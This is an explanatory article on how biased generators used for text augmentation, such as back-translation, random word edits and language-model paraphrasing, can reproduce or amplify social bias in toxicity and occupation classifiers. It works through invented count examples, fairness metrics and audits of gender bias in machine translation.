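# How biased generator models pass bias into augmented training text and the classifiers trained on it

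## What text augmentation is and what counts as bias

Text augmentation means adding altered copies of labelled texts, or new texts similar to them, to the set used to train a classifier. A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as toxic and harmless comments, and it learns to do so from examples that people have labelled. The extra texts come from a generator, which may be a translation system, a language model or a simple rule that moves words around. A generator that treats some social groups differently from others can change what a text says or whom it mentions, and the classifier then trains on the changed version.

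People usually augment text because labeling takes time and money. Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter (2021), in *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification*, give the example of software that picks out relevant messages during a disaster. The training data only exist once the disaster has begun, and the people who could label them are needed elsewhere. The other common reason is that some classes have very few examples. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, drew 5,000 training texts from GoEmotions, a collection of social-media comments sorted into 28 emotions, and some emotions had as few as three examples. A classifier trained on those texts alone reached an average F1 of 0.18 across the emotions (F1 is an accuracy score between 0 and 1, defined below). Back-translation and random word edits each raised it to about 0.28. The same methods made almost no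 difference on balanced datasets with plenty of examples.

The older methods are still in use, which matters because much of the evidence on bias concerns them. On the 28 emotions, all six of Inoshita's methods based on large language models scored below all four classical methods. The language models had only about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) also treats backtranslation and paraphrasing as viable methods for emotion classification.

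### One sentence through each method

The comment "My gay neighbour kindly fixed our broken fence" names a group but is harmless, and it is labelled "not toxic". The copies below are invented to show how augmentation works.

Back-translation sends the sentence into a second language, the pivot language, and then back again. For English the pivot is often German. nlpaug, a widely used programming library, defaults to one English-to-German model and one German-to-English model, and *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (2020) used the same pair of languages, taking six English candidates from each German sentence. The copy might read "My gay neighbour was kind enough to repair our broken fence." Something has happened along the way that the copy doesn't show: German has a male "Nachbar" and a female "Nachbarin", so the translation system had to pick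 a gender that the English left open. Here the return trip hides the choice, but in a longer text it could resurface as a pronoun. For languages with little training data there is also plain bad translation, and *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), on Hausa and Fongbe, notes that such errors can pass into the augmented data. (Bayer and colleagues prefer the name "round-trip translation", since strictly speaking only the second leg goes back.)

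Random word edits need no translation system. The standard method, *EDA* (easy data augmentation; Wei and Zou, 2019), picks one of four operations at random for each copy. It changes a fixed fraction of the sentence's words, commonly 5 or 10 percent, which is about one word in an eight-word sentence.

- **Synonym replacement** swaps a word for one of its synonyms from WordNet, an English dictionary organised by meaning. It skips function words such as "our". If it lands on "gay" and takes the older sense of the word, the result is "My merry neighbour kindly fixed our broken fence", and the group has vanished.
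- **Random insertion** takes a synonym of some word in the sentence and drops it in anywhere: "My gay busted neighbour kindly fixed our broken fence."
- **Random swap** exchanges two words: "My broken neighbour kindly fixed our gay fence."
- **Random deletion** removes each word with a fixed probability. At 10 percent, one copy in ten loses the word "gay", while about 43 percent of copies come out identical to the original.

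*How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* restricted the first operation to synonyms that are the same part of speech, so the verb in "to back the government" can't become "rear". This is a sensible fix, but it would still allow "gay" to become "merry" in the neighbour example, since both are adjectives.

A masked language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, predicts a hidden word from the words around it. To augment a text, the procedure hides a word and replaces it with one of the model's predictions. If it hides "gay" in "My gay neighbour kindly fixed our broken fence", the copy may be "My elderly neighbour kindly fixed our broken fence", which is fluent but mentions a different group. Bayer and colleagues explain that the predicted words fit the context but may not mean the same as the original. Some versions therefore also give the model the label, so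 that the new word suits the category. This does not keep the original group in the sentence, because "elderly" also suits the label "not toxic".

Large language models (the kind behind chatbots) can rewrite the whole text. Inoshita instructs the model to paraphrase while keeping the "original meaning and emotional tone exactly". A paraphrase might be "The guy next door, who's gay, was good enough to mend our fence", which reads well but makes the neighbour a man. In free generation, the model gets a category and perhaps a few examples, and writes a new text. It might write "My sister and her wife baked a cake for the whole street." Such a text has no single original, so nobody can check it for changed meaning as they could a paraphrase. Researchers can instead check whom a few thousand of these texts mention and how those people are portrayed.

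### The label that comes along

All of the copying methods rely on the assumption that the copy means the same as the original in every respect that matters for the task, so it can keep the original's label. Label copying means giving the copy that label without checking it. Bayer and colleagues call the assumed property label preservation and note that many transformations have it only with high probability. Li, Hou and Che (2021), in *Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing*, define a valid copy for classification as one with the same label as its source. Free generation relies on a similar assumption, that a text generated for a category belongs in it.

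The assumption is often safe for images, since a photograph of a cat rotated by ten degrees still shows a cat. Few edits to a sentence are as safe. Bayer and colleagues show that one random swap can turn "I did not like the movie, but the popcorn was good" into a sentence that praises the film and criticizes the popcorn. *Back-Translated Task Adaptive Pretraining* (2021) argues more broadly that EDA edits other than synonym replacement usually damage the meaning.

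Wei and Zou tested the assumption that edited sentences keep their labels. They trained a neural network to tell pros from cons in product reviews, made nine edited copies of each test sentence, and plotted the network's internal representations of the originals and copies in two dimensions. The copies clustered closely around their originals, so they concluded that the labels mostly survived. This is limited evidence, because if the network ignores a word, deleting that word won't change the representation, even if it changes the meaning for a human reader. The plot also shows only how the average sentence behaves on one task, so it gives no information about sentences that name a group.

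How much a lost or moved word matters depends on the task. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which studies how to identify expressions in Bengali text that refer to the same thing, found that back-translation shifted labels off the words they belonged to. It contrasts this with sentiment and topic labels, which depend on a text's overall meaning and so tolerate changes in wording. Toxicity labels can be less tolerant, because whether a comment about a group is an attack can depend on one "not" or on who does what to whom. People still augment toxicity data, and *Can We Achieve More with Less?* (2020) reports that both EDA and back-translation improved the detection of toxic comments overall.

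*GPT3Mix* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2021) generates a new label for each new text instead of copying one. It gives the language model GPT-3 two real labelled examples, has it write a third, and takes the label from the probabilities the model assigns to each class. The generated film review "Groundbreaking, disturbing" was labelled 75 percent positive and 25 percent negative. Starting from a thousandth of a standard sentiment dataset, training on these graded labels gave 71.2 percent accuracy, against 61.6 percent with only the model's most likely label. The label is now based on the new text, but the generator produces both, so any bias it has against a group can appear in both.

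### Where the trouble can come from

It helps to keep three sources apart, because a classifier that ends up unfair looks much the same whichever of them is to blame.

The first source of bias is the original data. If people online mostly mention gay people to insult them, then most training comments containing the word "gay" are toxic, and a classifier may learn to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Augmented text that faithfully copies the original data passes this bias on without adding to it.

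Bias can also come from the generator's own training data. A translation system that renders gender-neutral references to doctors as male will add that bias to any dataset it augments, including a balanced one.

The remaining source of bias is random damage to the text. Random deletion uses no trained model and removes every word with equal probability, but its effects can still be unequal. Take the toxic comment "I hate gay people". At a deletion rate of 10 percent, about nine copies in a hundred lose "hate" and keep "gay". Some of these read "I gay people" and are still labeled "toxic", so the only distinctive word left for a classifier to associate with the label is the name of the group. Deleting "idiot" from "You are an idiot" also leaves harmless words labeled "toxic", but "you are" appears in thousands of harmless comments that correct the mistake. An identity term (a word that names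 a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Black") may appear in far fewer. Synonym replacement also uses no trained model, but people compiled the dictionary, and its list of synonyms for a group's name reflects their choices.

Unfairness in a classifier trained on back-translated text is not enough to show that the translation system caused it. The classifier should be compared with the same classifier trained on the original data alone, and preferably also with one trained on randomly edited text.

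### Reproduction and amplification

Suppose a dataset has 100 comments that name gay people, 60 of them toxic and 40 harmless, and a generator makes one copy of each and keeps the label. If 60 percent of the copies that still name the group are toxic, the synthetic text has the same skew as its source. This is reproduction. Random deletion at 10 percent reproduces the skew on average, because it removes the group's name from 6 toxic copies and 4 harmless ones, which leaves 54 toxic out of 90. (This count misses the damage to "I hate gay people", so an unchanged share doesn't guarantee that the augmentation did no harm.) Now suppose a paraphrasing model drops the name from 20 harmless copies and no toxic ones. Then 60 of the remaining 80 are toxic, or 75 percent, though no label has changed. This is amplification, a larger skew than in the original data. A model can also reduce the skew. If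 it avoids naming the group in insults, it might drop the name from 30 toxic copies, and the toxic share would fall to 43 percent.

Amplification can also mean that the trained classifier, rather than the text, shows a larger skew than the original data. This can happen even when the synthetic text only reproduces the original skew, because of how classifiers learn.

Bayer and colleagues noted in 2021 that augmentation cannot remove every bias in the original data and might add new ones, since models like GPT can pass their own biases into the dataset. In the same year, Yoo and colleagues warned that GPT3Mix could spread biases even when its examples are unbiased, and that repeated rounds, each starting from the last round's output, could amplify them. Neither group measured the effect. Yoo and colleagues also suggested minimising the problem by using the generated texts only to train classifiers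 and then deleting them. This protects anyone who might have reused the texts, but it does little for the people the classifier is later used on, because the classifier keeps what it learned.

### Measuring an unfair classifier

Several common measures of unfairness can give conflicting results for the same classifier. For example, a classifier that flags toxic comments might be tested on 200 comments that mention gay people and 200 that don't, with half of each group toxic.

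| | Comments naming gay people | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments flagged (true positives) | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless comments flagged (false positives) | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The false-positive gap is the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates, here 20 percentage points. This gap matters in toxicity detection because a false positive is what Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, describe as unintentional censoring. The gap in true-positive rates is zero, so the classifier catches abuse equally well in both groups, and a study that reported only this gap would not show the problem. A classifier with neither gap satisfies equalized odds.

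Chi and colleagues combine the two by adding up how far each group's rate lies from the overall rate. With two groups that together cover all the test data, the sum equals the simple difference, so the example scores 0.20. With more groups, the sum has more terms and is no longer comparable with a two-group gap. "Group" refers to whom the text mentions or describes, not who wrote it. In their toxicity data, a comment's group depends on whom it mentions, and in their other dataset, of short biographies, the group is the gender of the person described.

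F1 combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors. For the comments naming gay people that is 160/210, or 0.76, and for the others 160/190, or 0.84, a gap of 0.08. Unfortunately, F1 gaps also depend on how common toxicity is in each group. Suppose the classifier caught 80 percent of toxic comments and wrongly flagged 10 percent of harmless ones in both groups, but only 20 of the 200 comments naming gay people were toxic. It would catch 16 of those and wrongly flag 18 harmless ones. The F1 for that group would be 0.59, and the gap would be 0.25, three times as large as before, even though the error rates were the same for both groups.

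## How a skewed generator changes what a classifier learns

A generator can only affect a classifier through the training texts, so much of the theory involves counting how often words appear with each label. Augmentation changes these counts for a word such as "gay", and the classifier learns from the new counts. The worked examples use invented hateful comments and engineers to keep the arithmetic simple.

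### How a group's name becomes a sign of toxicity

The problem first showed up in classifiers trained on comments written by people, without augmentation. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. The network gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so roughly 58 percent of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A classifier that used only this word would be right more often than wrong if it flagged every comment containing it. By comparison, "Muslim" was about twice as common in toxic comments as in all comments, and "feminist" was equally common in both.

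A neural network can learn from context which uses of a word are insults, but if its training data has too few harmless uses, it can learn to treat the word itself as an insult. Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly, then retraining. They compared false-positive rates across identity terms on simple template sentences. The sum of the differences between terms fell by 29 percent, so most of the unfairness remained. Adding the same number of random passages raised the sum by 5 percent, which suggests that the improvement came from the content of the added passages, not their number.

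Labels can also be skewed, though Dixon and colleagues took them as given. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train abuse detectors. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. Annotators had more often labeled a tweet offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in one collection) or abusive (0.35 in the other) when this estimate was higher. A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3 percent, compared with 87.5), presumably because annotators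 had labeled most of those tweets offensive.

Part of the skew came from annotators not recognizing the dialect. Sap and colleagues had new annotators rate 1,351 tweets, scoring 1 if the tweet could offend anyone, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 for "no". Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55. When the instructions named the dialect, the average fell to 0.44. Three quarters of these annotators were white, so the exact figures might not hold for another group. Label copying multiplies these mistakes, since every copy of a wrongly labelled tweet keeps the wrong label.

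### Copies that lose the group's name

In an invented set of 1,000 comments, 200 contain an identity term, and 100 of those are hateful and 100 harmless. Of the other 800, 100 are hateful and 700 harmless. A generator makes k copies of every comment, and each copy keeps its original's label. The generator drops the identity term from 10 percent of the hateful copies and 40 percent of the harmless ones.

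A paraphrasing model could plausibly produce uneven rates like these, because "I hate gay people" makes no sense without the group, whereas "My gay neighbour kindly fixed our broken fence" reads well without "gay". Comparing originals with their copies would test whether real generators behave this way.

Each set of copies adds 90 hateful and 60 harmless comments that still have the term. The hateful share among comments with the term is therefore

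(100 + 90k) / (200 + 150k).

| Copies per comment | Hateful, with the term | Harmless, with the term | Hateful share | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 7.0 |
| 1 | 190 | 160 | 54.3% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 460 | 340 | 57.5% | 9.2 |
| very many | | | just under 60% | just under 10.1 |

The share can't pass 60 percent, because that is the share among the copies alone (90 out of 150), and adding the originals can only lower it.

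The odds ratio is the odds of hatefulness among comments with the term divided by the odds among comments without it. Each group's odds are its number of hateful comments divided by its number of harmless ones. In the original data, the odds are 100/100, or 1, with the term and 100/700, or one seventh, without it, so the ratio is 7. After one round of copying, the odds are 190/160 with the term and 210/1,440 without it, since the copies that lost the term now belong to the second group. The ratio is then about 8.1. If a logistic regression has the term as its only input, the weight it learns for the term is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so the weight rises from 1.95 to 2.10.

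The shift in the hateful share depends only on how the two survival rates compare: 90 percent of hateful copies keep the term and 60 percent of harmless ones do, so the odds among the copies are 1.5 times the original odds. With the rates reversed, the hateful share after one copy would fall to 45.7 percent. If the generator dropped the term from 25 percent of both kinds, the share would stay at 50 percent, as with random deletion, but the odds ratio would actually fall, to about 6.3, because the comments that lost the term would make the comparison group more hateful. (There would still be fewer examples of the group to learn from.)

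The effect of a move from 50 to 54.3 percent depends on what else is in the comment. If the term were the only clue, a classifier that flags everything above 50 percent would go from the borderline to flagging every comment with the term. Real comments contain other words, so only those already near the threshold would be classified differently. No general formula converts a shift in training counts into a false-positive rate. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should learn to predict a model's properties from its training, and judge that work on fairness has fallen behind other fields in doing so.

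The same arithmetic applies to dialect. A paraphrasing model that turned harmless tweets in African American English into standard English, but left insulting ones unchanged, would strengthen the link between the dialect and the "offensive" label. If it standardized harmless and insulting tweets equally, the link would weaken. Image augmentation can also affect classes unevenly. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) examines why strong alterations lower accuracy on some classes of image in particular.

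Some methods change identity terms on purpose, without regard to the label. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) made copies of training texts, replacing one group's name with another's or with a placeholder. They measured how much a comment's score changed when they swapped the group it named. Training on the copies cut the average change from 0.0084 to 0.0045 on toxic comments and from 0.067 to 0.031 on hate speech, but lowered accuracy by one or two points. The test swaps came from the same list of terms as the training copies, which favours the method. Still, the result fits the calculation that a group's name is a poor clue to the label when every group's name appears with a similar mix of labels.

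### Always choosing the likelier word

A generator can also distort the data through choices that each look reasonable. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 sentences about engineers, 300 with "she" and 700 with "he", and someone back-translates them through Finnish, which uses "hän" for both, so the system translating back has to choose a pronoun. If it always picks the more likely one, and that is "he", all 1,000 copies contain "he". The combined set then has 300 sentences with "she" out of 2,000, so their share falls from 30 percent to 15 percent. With four copies per sentence, it would fall to 6 percent.

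A system that randomly chose "she" 30 percent of the time would keep the share of women at 30 percent, but on average it would change 210 of the sentences about women into sentences about men, and 210 the other way. The share would stay at 30 percent only if the translation system had the right probabilities. If the system's own training text described nine in ten engineers as male, random choice would put "she" in only 10 percent of the copies and 20 percent of the combined set.

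Suppose the original data also includes 1,000 sentences about teachers, 600 of them with "she", and the system returns "she" for every teacher. In the original data, a third of the sentences with "she" are about engineers (300 of 900). Adding the system's output brings the number of sentences with "she" to 1,900, of which 300, or 16 percent, are about engineers. For a classifier that sorts short biographies by occupation, the combined data would be much stronger evidence that a woman with an ambiguous job description is a teacher.

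Something similar happens in real translation systems. They usually look for the most probable sentence with beam search, which builds a translation word by word and keeps a handful of the most probable versions at each step. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling, which draws each word at random according to its probability. In German-to-English translation, when the human translation had "she", sampling correctly produced it 35 percent of the time and beam search 4 percent. Beam search also replaced female pronouns with male ones more often than sampling did, and never the other way round.

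To match the two systems on translation quality, Roberts and colleagues trained the one using beam search for only a third of a pass through the data, so some of the difference could come from poor training. However, their fully trained systems differed in the same direction, with beam search favouring whichever pronoun was more frequent. In translations into English, it favoured male pronouns, which were more common in the training text. In translations into German, it favoured "sie", which is more common than "er" ("he") because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

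On a fully trained system, beam search scored 14 points higher than sampling on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. In an example from *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), sampling added "Mr President" to a sentence that addressed nobody. That paper uses "back-translation" in a different sense, to mean a one-way translation that creates sentence pairs for training a translation system. Despite such errors, sampled text trained better systems than beam-search text did when there was plenty of human data. The beam-search text was slightly more predictable than human writing, and the sampled text was far less predictable.

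Large language models normally do sample, but Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that random sampling may not produce the right proportions. They asked GPT-4o to choose between two options, one 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, and repeated the request 200 times. It chose the first option every time. When asked to describe the distribution in a single answer, it did so correctly. Models did worse after they were trained to follow instructions, and in one family whose intermediate stages are public, the error grew at each stage.

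Paraphrasing is a different task from following a stated distribution, so the result doesn't show how often a paraphrasing model would write "she". But it does mean we shouldn't assume that a chatbot's outputs match the proportions in its training data. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning made models sample more accurately, and points out that making outputs more varied isn't enough, since the aim is to match specific proportions. If the original text had "she" and "he" engineers in a ratio of 30 to 70, an even split would be more varied but wouldn't match that ratio.

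### Feedback loops and models that behave like samplers

The best-developed theory of this kind concerns models that supply training data for their successors. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with no visible difference between the two groups. The most accurate strategy is to label everyone a nurse. If people post those labels online and the next model trains on them, the share of women labeled as doctors in the data falls. A model that labeled a random two thirds of the women nurses and the rest doctors would make more individual mistakes but preserve the proportion.

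Taori and Hashimoto turned this into a guarantee. In each round, the dataset grows by m examples labelled by people and k examples labelled by the current model, and a new model trains on everything so far. Let δ be the calibration error, the most by which the bias in a model's labels can differ from the bias in its training data. The bias in the model's labels then never differs from that of the original human data by more than

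((m + k) / m) × δ,

however many rounds there are. If people label half of the new examples, the multiplier is 2. If they label a fifth, it is 5, so an error of 1 percentage point could become at most 5. A model that samples accurately from the distribution it has learned has a small δ, which is why sampling makes the loop stable.

The guarantee requires fresh human data in every round, because the multiplier becomes infinite when m is zero. The calibration error must not grow with the dataset, and it must stay small however the training labels change. The inputs, such as the photographs, must also come from the same distribution in every round. Back-translation and paraphrasing break that last condition because they rewrite the inputs and keep the labels, whereas Taori and Hashimoto's models only label the inputs they are given. The bound therefore doesn't apply directly to a classifier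 trained on augmented text, though the reasoning about most likely answers does.

In their experiments, the growth in bias depended heavily on the model's initial error. In an image dataset that was half dogs, the share of images the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 points over the whole run when the model labelled 80 percent of the new examples, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Accuracy improved throughout because the dataset kept growing. Bias grew much more with photographs of activities whose participants were about 70 percent female. The first model already labelled 90 percent of participants female, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97 percent when most of the new data was model-labelled and 95 percent when half was. Activities with mostly male participants drifted the other way, so each group became more like its own majority, as with the engineers and teachers.

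A third experiment used text. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences, and its completions made up 80 percent of the new training data in each round. With a form of sampling, 14.5 percent of completions were toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. With beam search, the share fell to 11.5 percent. Since 23 percent of the human completions were toxic, the model was already less toxic than its data. Beam search widened this gap, so amplification can also make text less harmful. Beam search also raised the average number of quotation marks per completion from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than the bound predicted. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated δ from the first model alone, and δ is not guaranteed to stay small for language models that use beam search.

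Deliberately overtraining GPT-2 until it nearly memorized its examples reduced quotation marks under beam search to 0.8 per completion, close to the 0.6 with sampling. But the model became much worse at predicting new text, so this result is more useful as evidence for the theory than as a practical remedy.

### Copying only the hateful comments

So far the generator has copied every text. People who augment because one class is rare often copy only that class, and this can cause unfairness even with a perfect generator.

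Adding four faithful copies of each hateful comment to the earlier set of 1,000 raises the hateful share from 50 to 83 percent among comments with the identity term (500 of 600) and from 12.5 to 42 percent among those without it (500 of 1,200). The odds that a comment is hateful become five times as large in both groups, so the odds ratio is still 7. By that measure, the augmentation has reproduced the original skew without increasing it.

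Suppose a moderation system flags any comment with an estimated probability of hatefulness above 0.6. If the term is the only clue, the original classifier flags no comments, since 0.5 and 0.125 are both below the threshold. After augmentation, it flags every comment with the term and none without it, so the false-positive gap grows from zero to 100 percentage points. Real classifiers use other clues too, so the gap would grow less, but harmless comments naming the group would still tend to reach the threshold sooner because they start closer to it.

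In principle, this kind of damage is simple to repair by raising the threshold. A threshold of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. Multiplying by five gives odds of 7.5, or a threshold of about 0.88, which restores the classifier's original behavior. No single adjustment of this kind can fix the uneven dropping of identity terms, because that changes the odds by different factors in the two groups. The repair also requires someone to notice that the proportion of hateful comments in the training set no longer matches real life. Someone who checks only F1 on a balanced dataset could easily miss the mismatch.

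Dixon and colleagues also added examples of only one class, but they added harmless passages that named the groups with too few harmless examples. Adding examples of one class can therefore widen or narrow a fairness gap, depending on which texts are added.

### Rewriting the last round's copies

The 60 percent ceiling for the dropped identity terms held because every copy came from an original. Suppose the generator rewrites its own output. After the first round, 90 of the 100 hateful comments and 60 of the 100 harmless ones still contain the term. Rewriting only those leaves 81 and 36, and a third round leaves about 73 and 22. The hateful share of comments with the term rises from 60 percent to 69 and then 77. Each round multiplies the odds that such a comment is hateful by 1.5, so the share approaches 100 percent as the rounds continue.

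Comments that name the group also become rarer. After ten rounds, 98 percent of them would be hateful, but a classifier would have only about 35 hateful ones and fewer than one harmless one to learn from.

Keeping the earlier texts slows the process. If the training set includes the originals and every round's copies, the share is 54.3 percent after one round, 58.0 after two and 61.2 after three. It still passes 60 percent, and its new ceiling is 80 percent. In Taori and Hashimoto's loop, new human examples arrive every round, whereas here the number of originals stays at 1,000 as the copies accumulate.

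These figures assume that the generator drops terms at the same rate in every round, which is probably too pessimistic. The comments that still name the group after two rewrites may be the ones where the name is hardest to remove, in which case later rounds would remove fewer names. A generator that always chooses the likelier word turns every engineer into "he" in the first pass, so further passes change nothing more. Only experiments can show how real models behave. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measures the effect on biographies by training models on text from earlier models.

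### Measuring amplification

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, proposed a measure of how much a model amplifies the bias in its training data. It separates errors in which a person's group affects the predicted label from errors in which the label affects the predicted group. An older measure, which combined the two, showed for example that a system describing photographs linked keyboards with men more strongly than its training data did. Wang and Russakovsky found that the system guessed male too often when a keyboard was present, but reported too few keyboards in pictures of men.

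For a toxicity classifier the group is already in the text, so only the path from group to label matters. For each pair of group and label, the measure starts with the difference

P(predicted label | group) − P(label | group),

which is the share of the group's texts that the classifier gives the label minus the share that have it in the data. If the group and the label already go together more often than chance, a rise counts as amplification. If they go together less often than chance, a fall does. The measure averages these contributions over all pairs. *DPA* (2024), a later metric, keeps the distinction between the two directions.

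Suppose a classifier trained on the data with one copy per comment flags 54.3 percent of comments with the identity term and 12.7 percent of those without it, the same rates as in that data. Compared with the original data, the rate with the term is 4.3 points higher, which counts as amplification. The rate without the term is 0.2 points higher, which is subtracted because comments without the term were less hateful than average. The measured amplification is (4.3 − 0.2)/2, or about 2 points. Compared with the augmented data, it is exactly zero. The measure therefore detects the generator's effect only when the original dataset is the baseline, and the usual practice of comparing a model with its own training set misses it.

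The decision threshold can matter even more. If the classifier trained on extra copies of hateful comments flagged 83 and 42 percent of the two groups, the measure would again give about 2 points, because the large increases nearly cancel. With the threshold of 0.6, it flags 100 percent of one group and none of the other, and the measure gives 31 points. Wang and Russakovsky found a similar sensitivity in real data, where adjusting the threshold so that a model predicted men as often as they appeared cut the older measure from 0.040 to 0.001 without retraining.

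A perfectly accurate classifier always scores zero for bias amplification, which makes sense only if the labels are worth reproducing. A model that matched every annotation Sap and colleagues studied would show no amplification and would still label too many tweets in African American English as offensive. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It showed almost no amplification but a large gap in false positives between two racial groups.

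Bias in generated text is also hard to measure because there is no correct answer for how many engineers should be women. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in pronouns for a set of occupations. The same outputs amplified bias relative to an even split between men and women, but reduced it relative to US employment figures. For augmentation, the original dataset is a natural baseline, but any skew in that dataset carries over into the baseline.

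Fairness measures can vary a lot between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, even when accuracy barely changes. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 fairness papers and found that 25 reported results without error bars. A 2-point difference in a fairness measure between one run with augmentation and one without could easily be due to chance.

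## What audits of translation systems show about gender, age and race

The calculations so far used invented rates for how often a generator drops a group's name or turns "she" into "he". Audits measure how real translation systems behave. An auditor takes sentences that differ only in the group they mention, or texts by writers of known age and gender, runs them through the system and compares the translations. The evidence is strongest on gender. It is patchier on race, and the best of it concerns names.

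### Who the writer seems to be

Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari (2020), in *You Sound Just Like Your Father*, asked whether translation changes how old and how male a writer sounds. They used Trustpilot customer reviews in German, French, Italian, Dutch and English, along with each reviewer's age and gender. For each language they drew about 400 reviews, half of them by women (48 percent in Italian, where men had written most of the reviews), and matched the reviewers' ages to the national population. They then used Google Translate, Bing and DeepL to translate the English reviews into the other four languages, and the reviews in those languages into English.

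Hovy and colleagues trained a classifier for each language on about 5,000 other reviews to predict the writer's gender from sequences of two to six characters. They applied the original language's classifier to the original reviews and the target language's classifier to the translations. The table gives the percentage of reviews that the classifiers attributed to women.

| | Original | Google | Bing | DeepL |
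|---|---|---|---|---|
| German into English | 48 | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| Italian into English | 47 | 37 | 43 | 36 |
| Dutch into English | 49 | 47 | 47 | 44 |
| French into English | 47 | 49 | 48 | 49 |
| English into German | 49 | 59 | 58 | 58 |
| English into Italian | 49 | 45 | 44 | 41 |
| English into Dutch | 49 | 40 | 43 | 40 |
| English into French | 49 | 49 | 52 | 54 |

With 400 reviews, chance alone can move a percentage by about five points either way, so the French figures show no clear change, but the German figures do. All three systems made a balanced set of German reviews look nearly two-thirds male when translated into English, yet made English reviews look more female when translated into German. Translation between Italian and English made reviews look more male in both directions.

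Hovy and colleagues think the systems learned from too much text by older men. That can't fully explain the German results, and they suggest that the female shift could be the inverse of the male one. This could happen if German and English reviews consistently differ, perhaps in formality or in the products people review. Even a perfectly faithful translation would preserve that difference, which could lead the English classifier to predict too many male writers and the German classifier too many female ones.

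The classifiers are also weak. Their F1 for gender was between 0.62 and 0.66, when guessing at random would score about 0.5. Suppose the English classifier, at 0.62, is right about 62 percent of the time for men and women alike. It would then attribute 38 percent of reviews to women even if men had written all of them. It attributed only 35 to 37 percent of the German translations to women, so by its own standard they look more male than a set with no women in it. That suggests it was reacting to something besides the writer's gender. (It can't have been reacting to machine translation in general, or the French reviews would have shifted too.)

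The age results deserve less weight because the classifiers were weak, with F1 between 0.45 and 0.53. They overestimated the size of the most common age group, 25 to 54, as weak classifiers tend to do. When Hovy and colleagues divided the writers by decade instead, they found most of the excess among people in their fifties and concluded that English translations sound much older than their writers are. They warn, however, that the classifiers did worse on decades and that the sample may no longer have matched the population.

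A change in how the writer sounds matters for augmentation only if style is correlated with the label, as it was in the tweets where annotators had labeled African American English offensive. If every review sounds slightly more male, regardless of its label, a sentiment classifier would learn little from the change.

### Pronouns and job titles

Translation systems also have to settle the gender of the people a text describes. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 1,019 job titles into sentences of the form "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages whose pronouns leave gender open. In April 2018, Google Translate rendered 59 percent of them in English with "he", 12 percent with "she" and 16 percent with a neutral pronoun. (The rest had no pronoun that the researchers could extract.)

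One in six gendered pronouns was female, although women held 41 percent of the listed jobs according to US labour statistics. In architecture and engineering, women made up 16 percent of workers, but 3 percent of gendered pronouns were female. Even in healthcare, where at least three-quarters of workers were women, "he" was twice as common as "she". Measured against the US workforce, this is amplification, though US figures may not be the right baseline for a sentence in Malay.

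The pronouns in the translations depended heavily on the source language. From Malay, 88 percent of the sentences were translated with "he" and 4 percent with "she". From Finnish, the figures were 57 and 34 percent, and healthcare jobs got "she" more often than "he". More than half of the Basque sentences kept a neutral pronoun. If someone back-translates biographies through a language without gendered pronouns, their choice of language therefore affects how many of the women are still called "she", probably without their knowing it.

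English sentences often contain a clue to gender that translation systems can miss. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer showed this in 2019 with a test set called WinoMT, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2022). Some systems gave a job title the wrong gender even when a pronoun in the sentence made the gender clear. Wang and colleagues tested a subtler clue, first names. In "Gloria is the developer of the company", "the developer" should become "die Entwicklerin" in German, but one system wrote "der Entwickler", the masculine form. Across 30 sentence patterns in German and French, three commercial systems chose the right form for at least 96 percent of men's names but only 58 to 89 percent of women's names. One small research system almost never recognized a woman's name.

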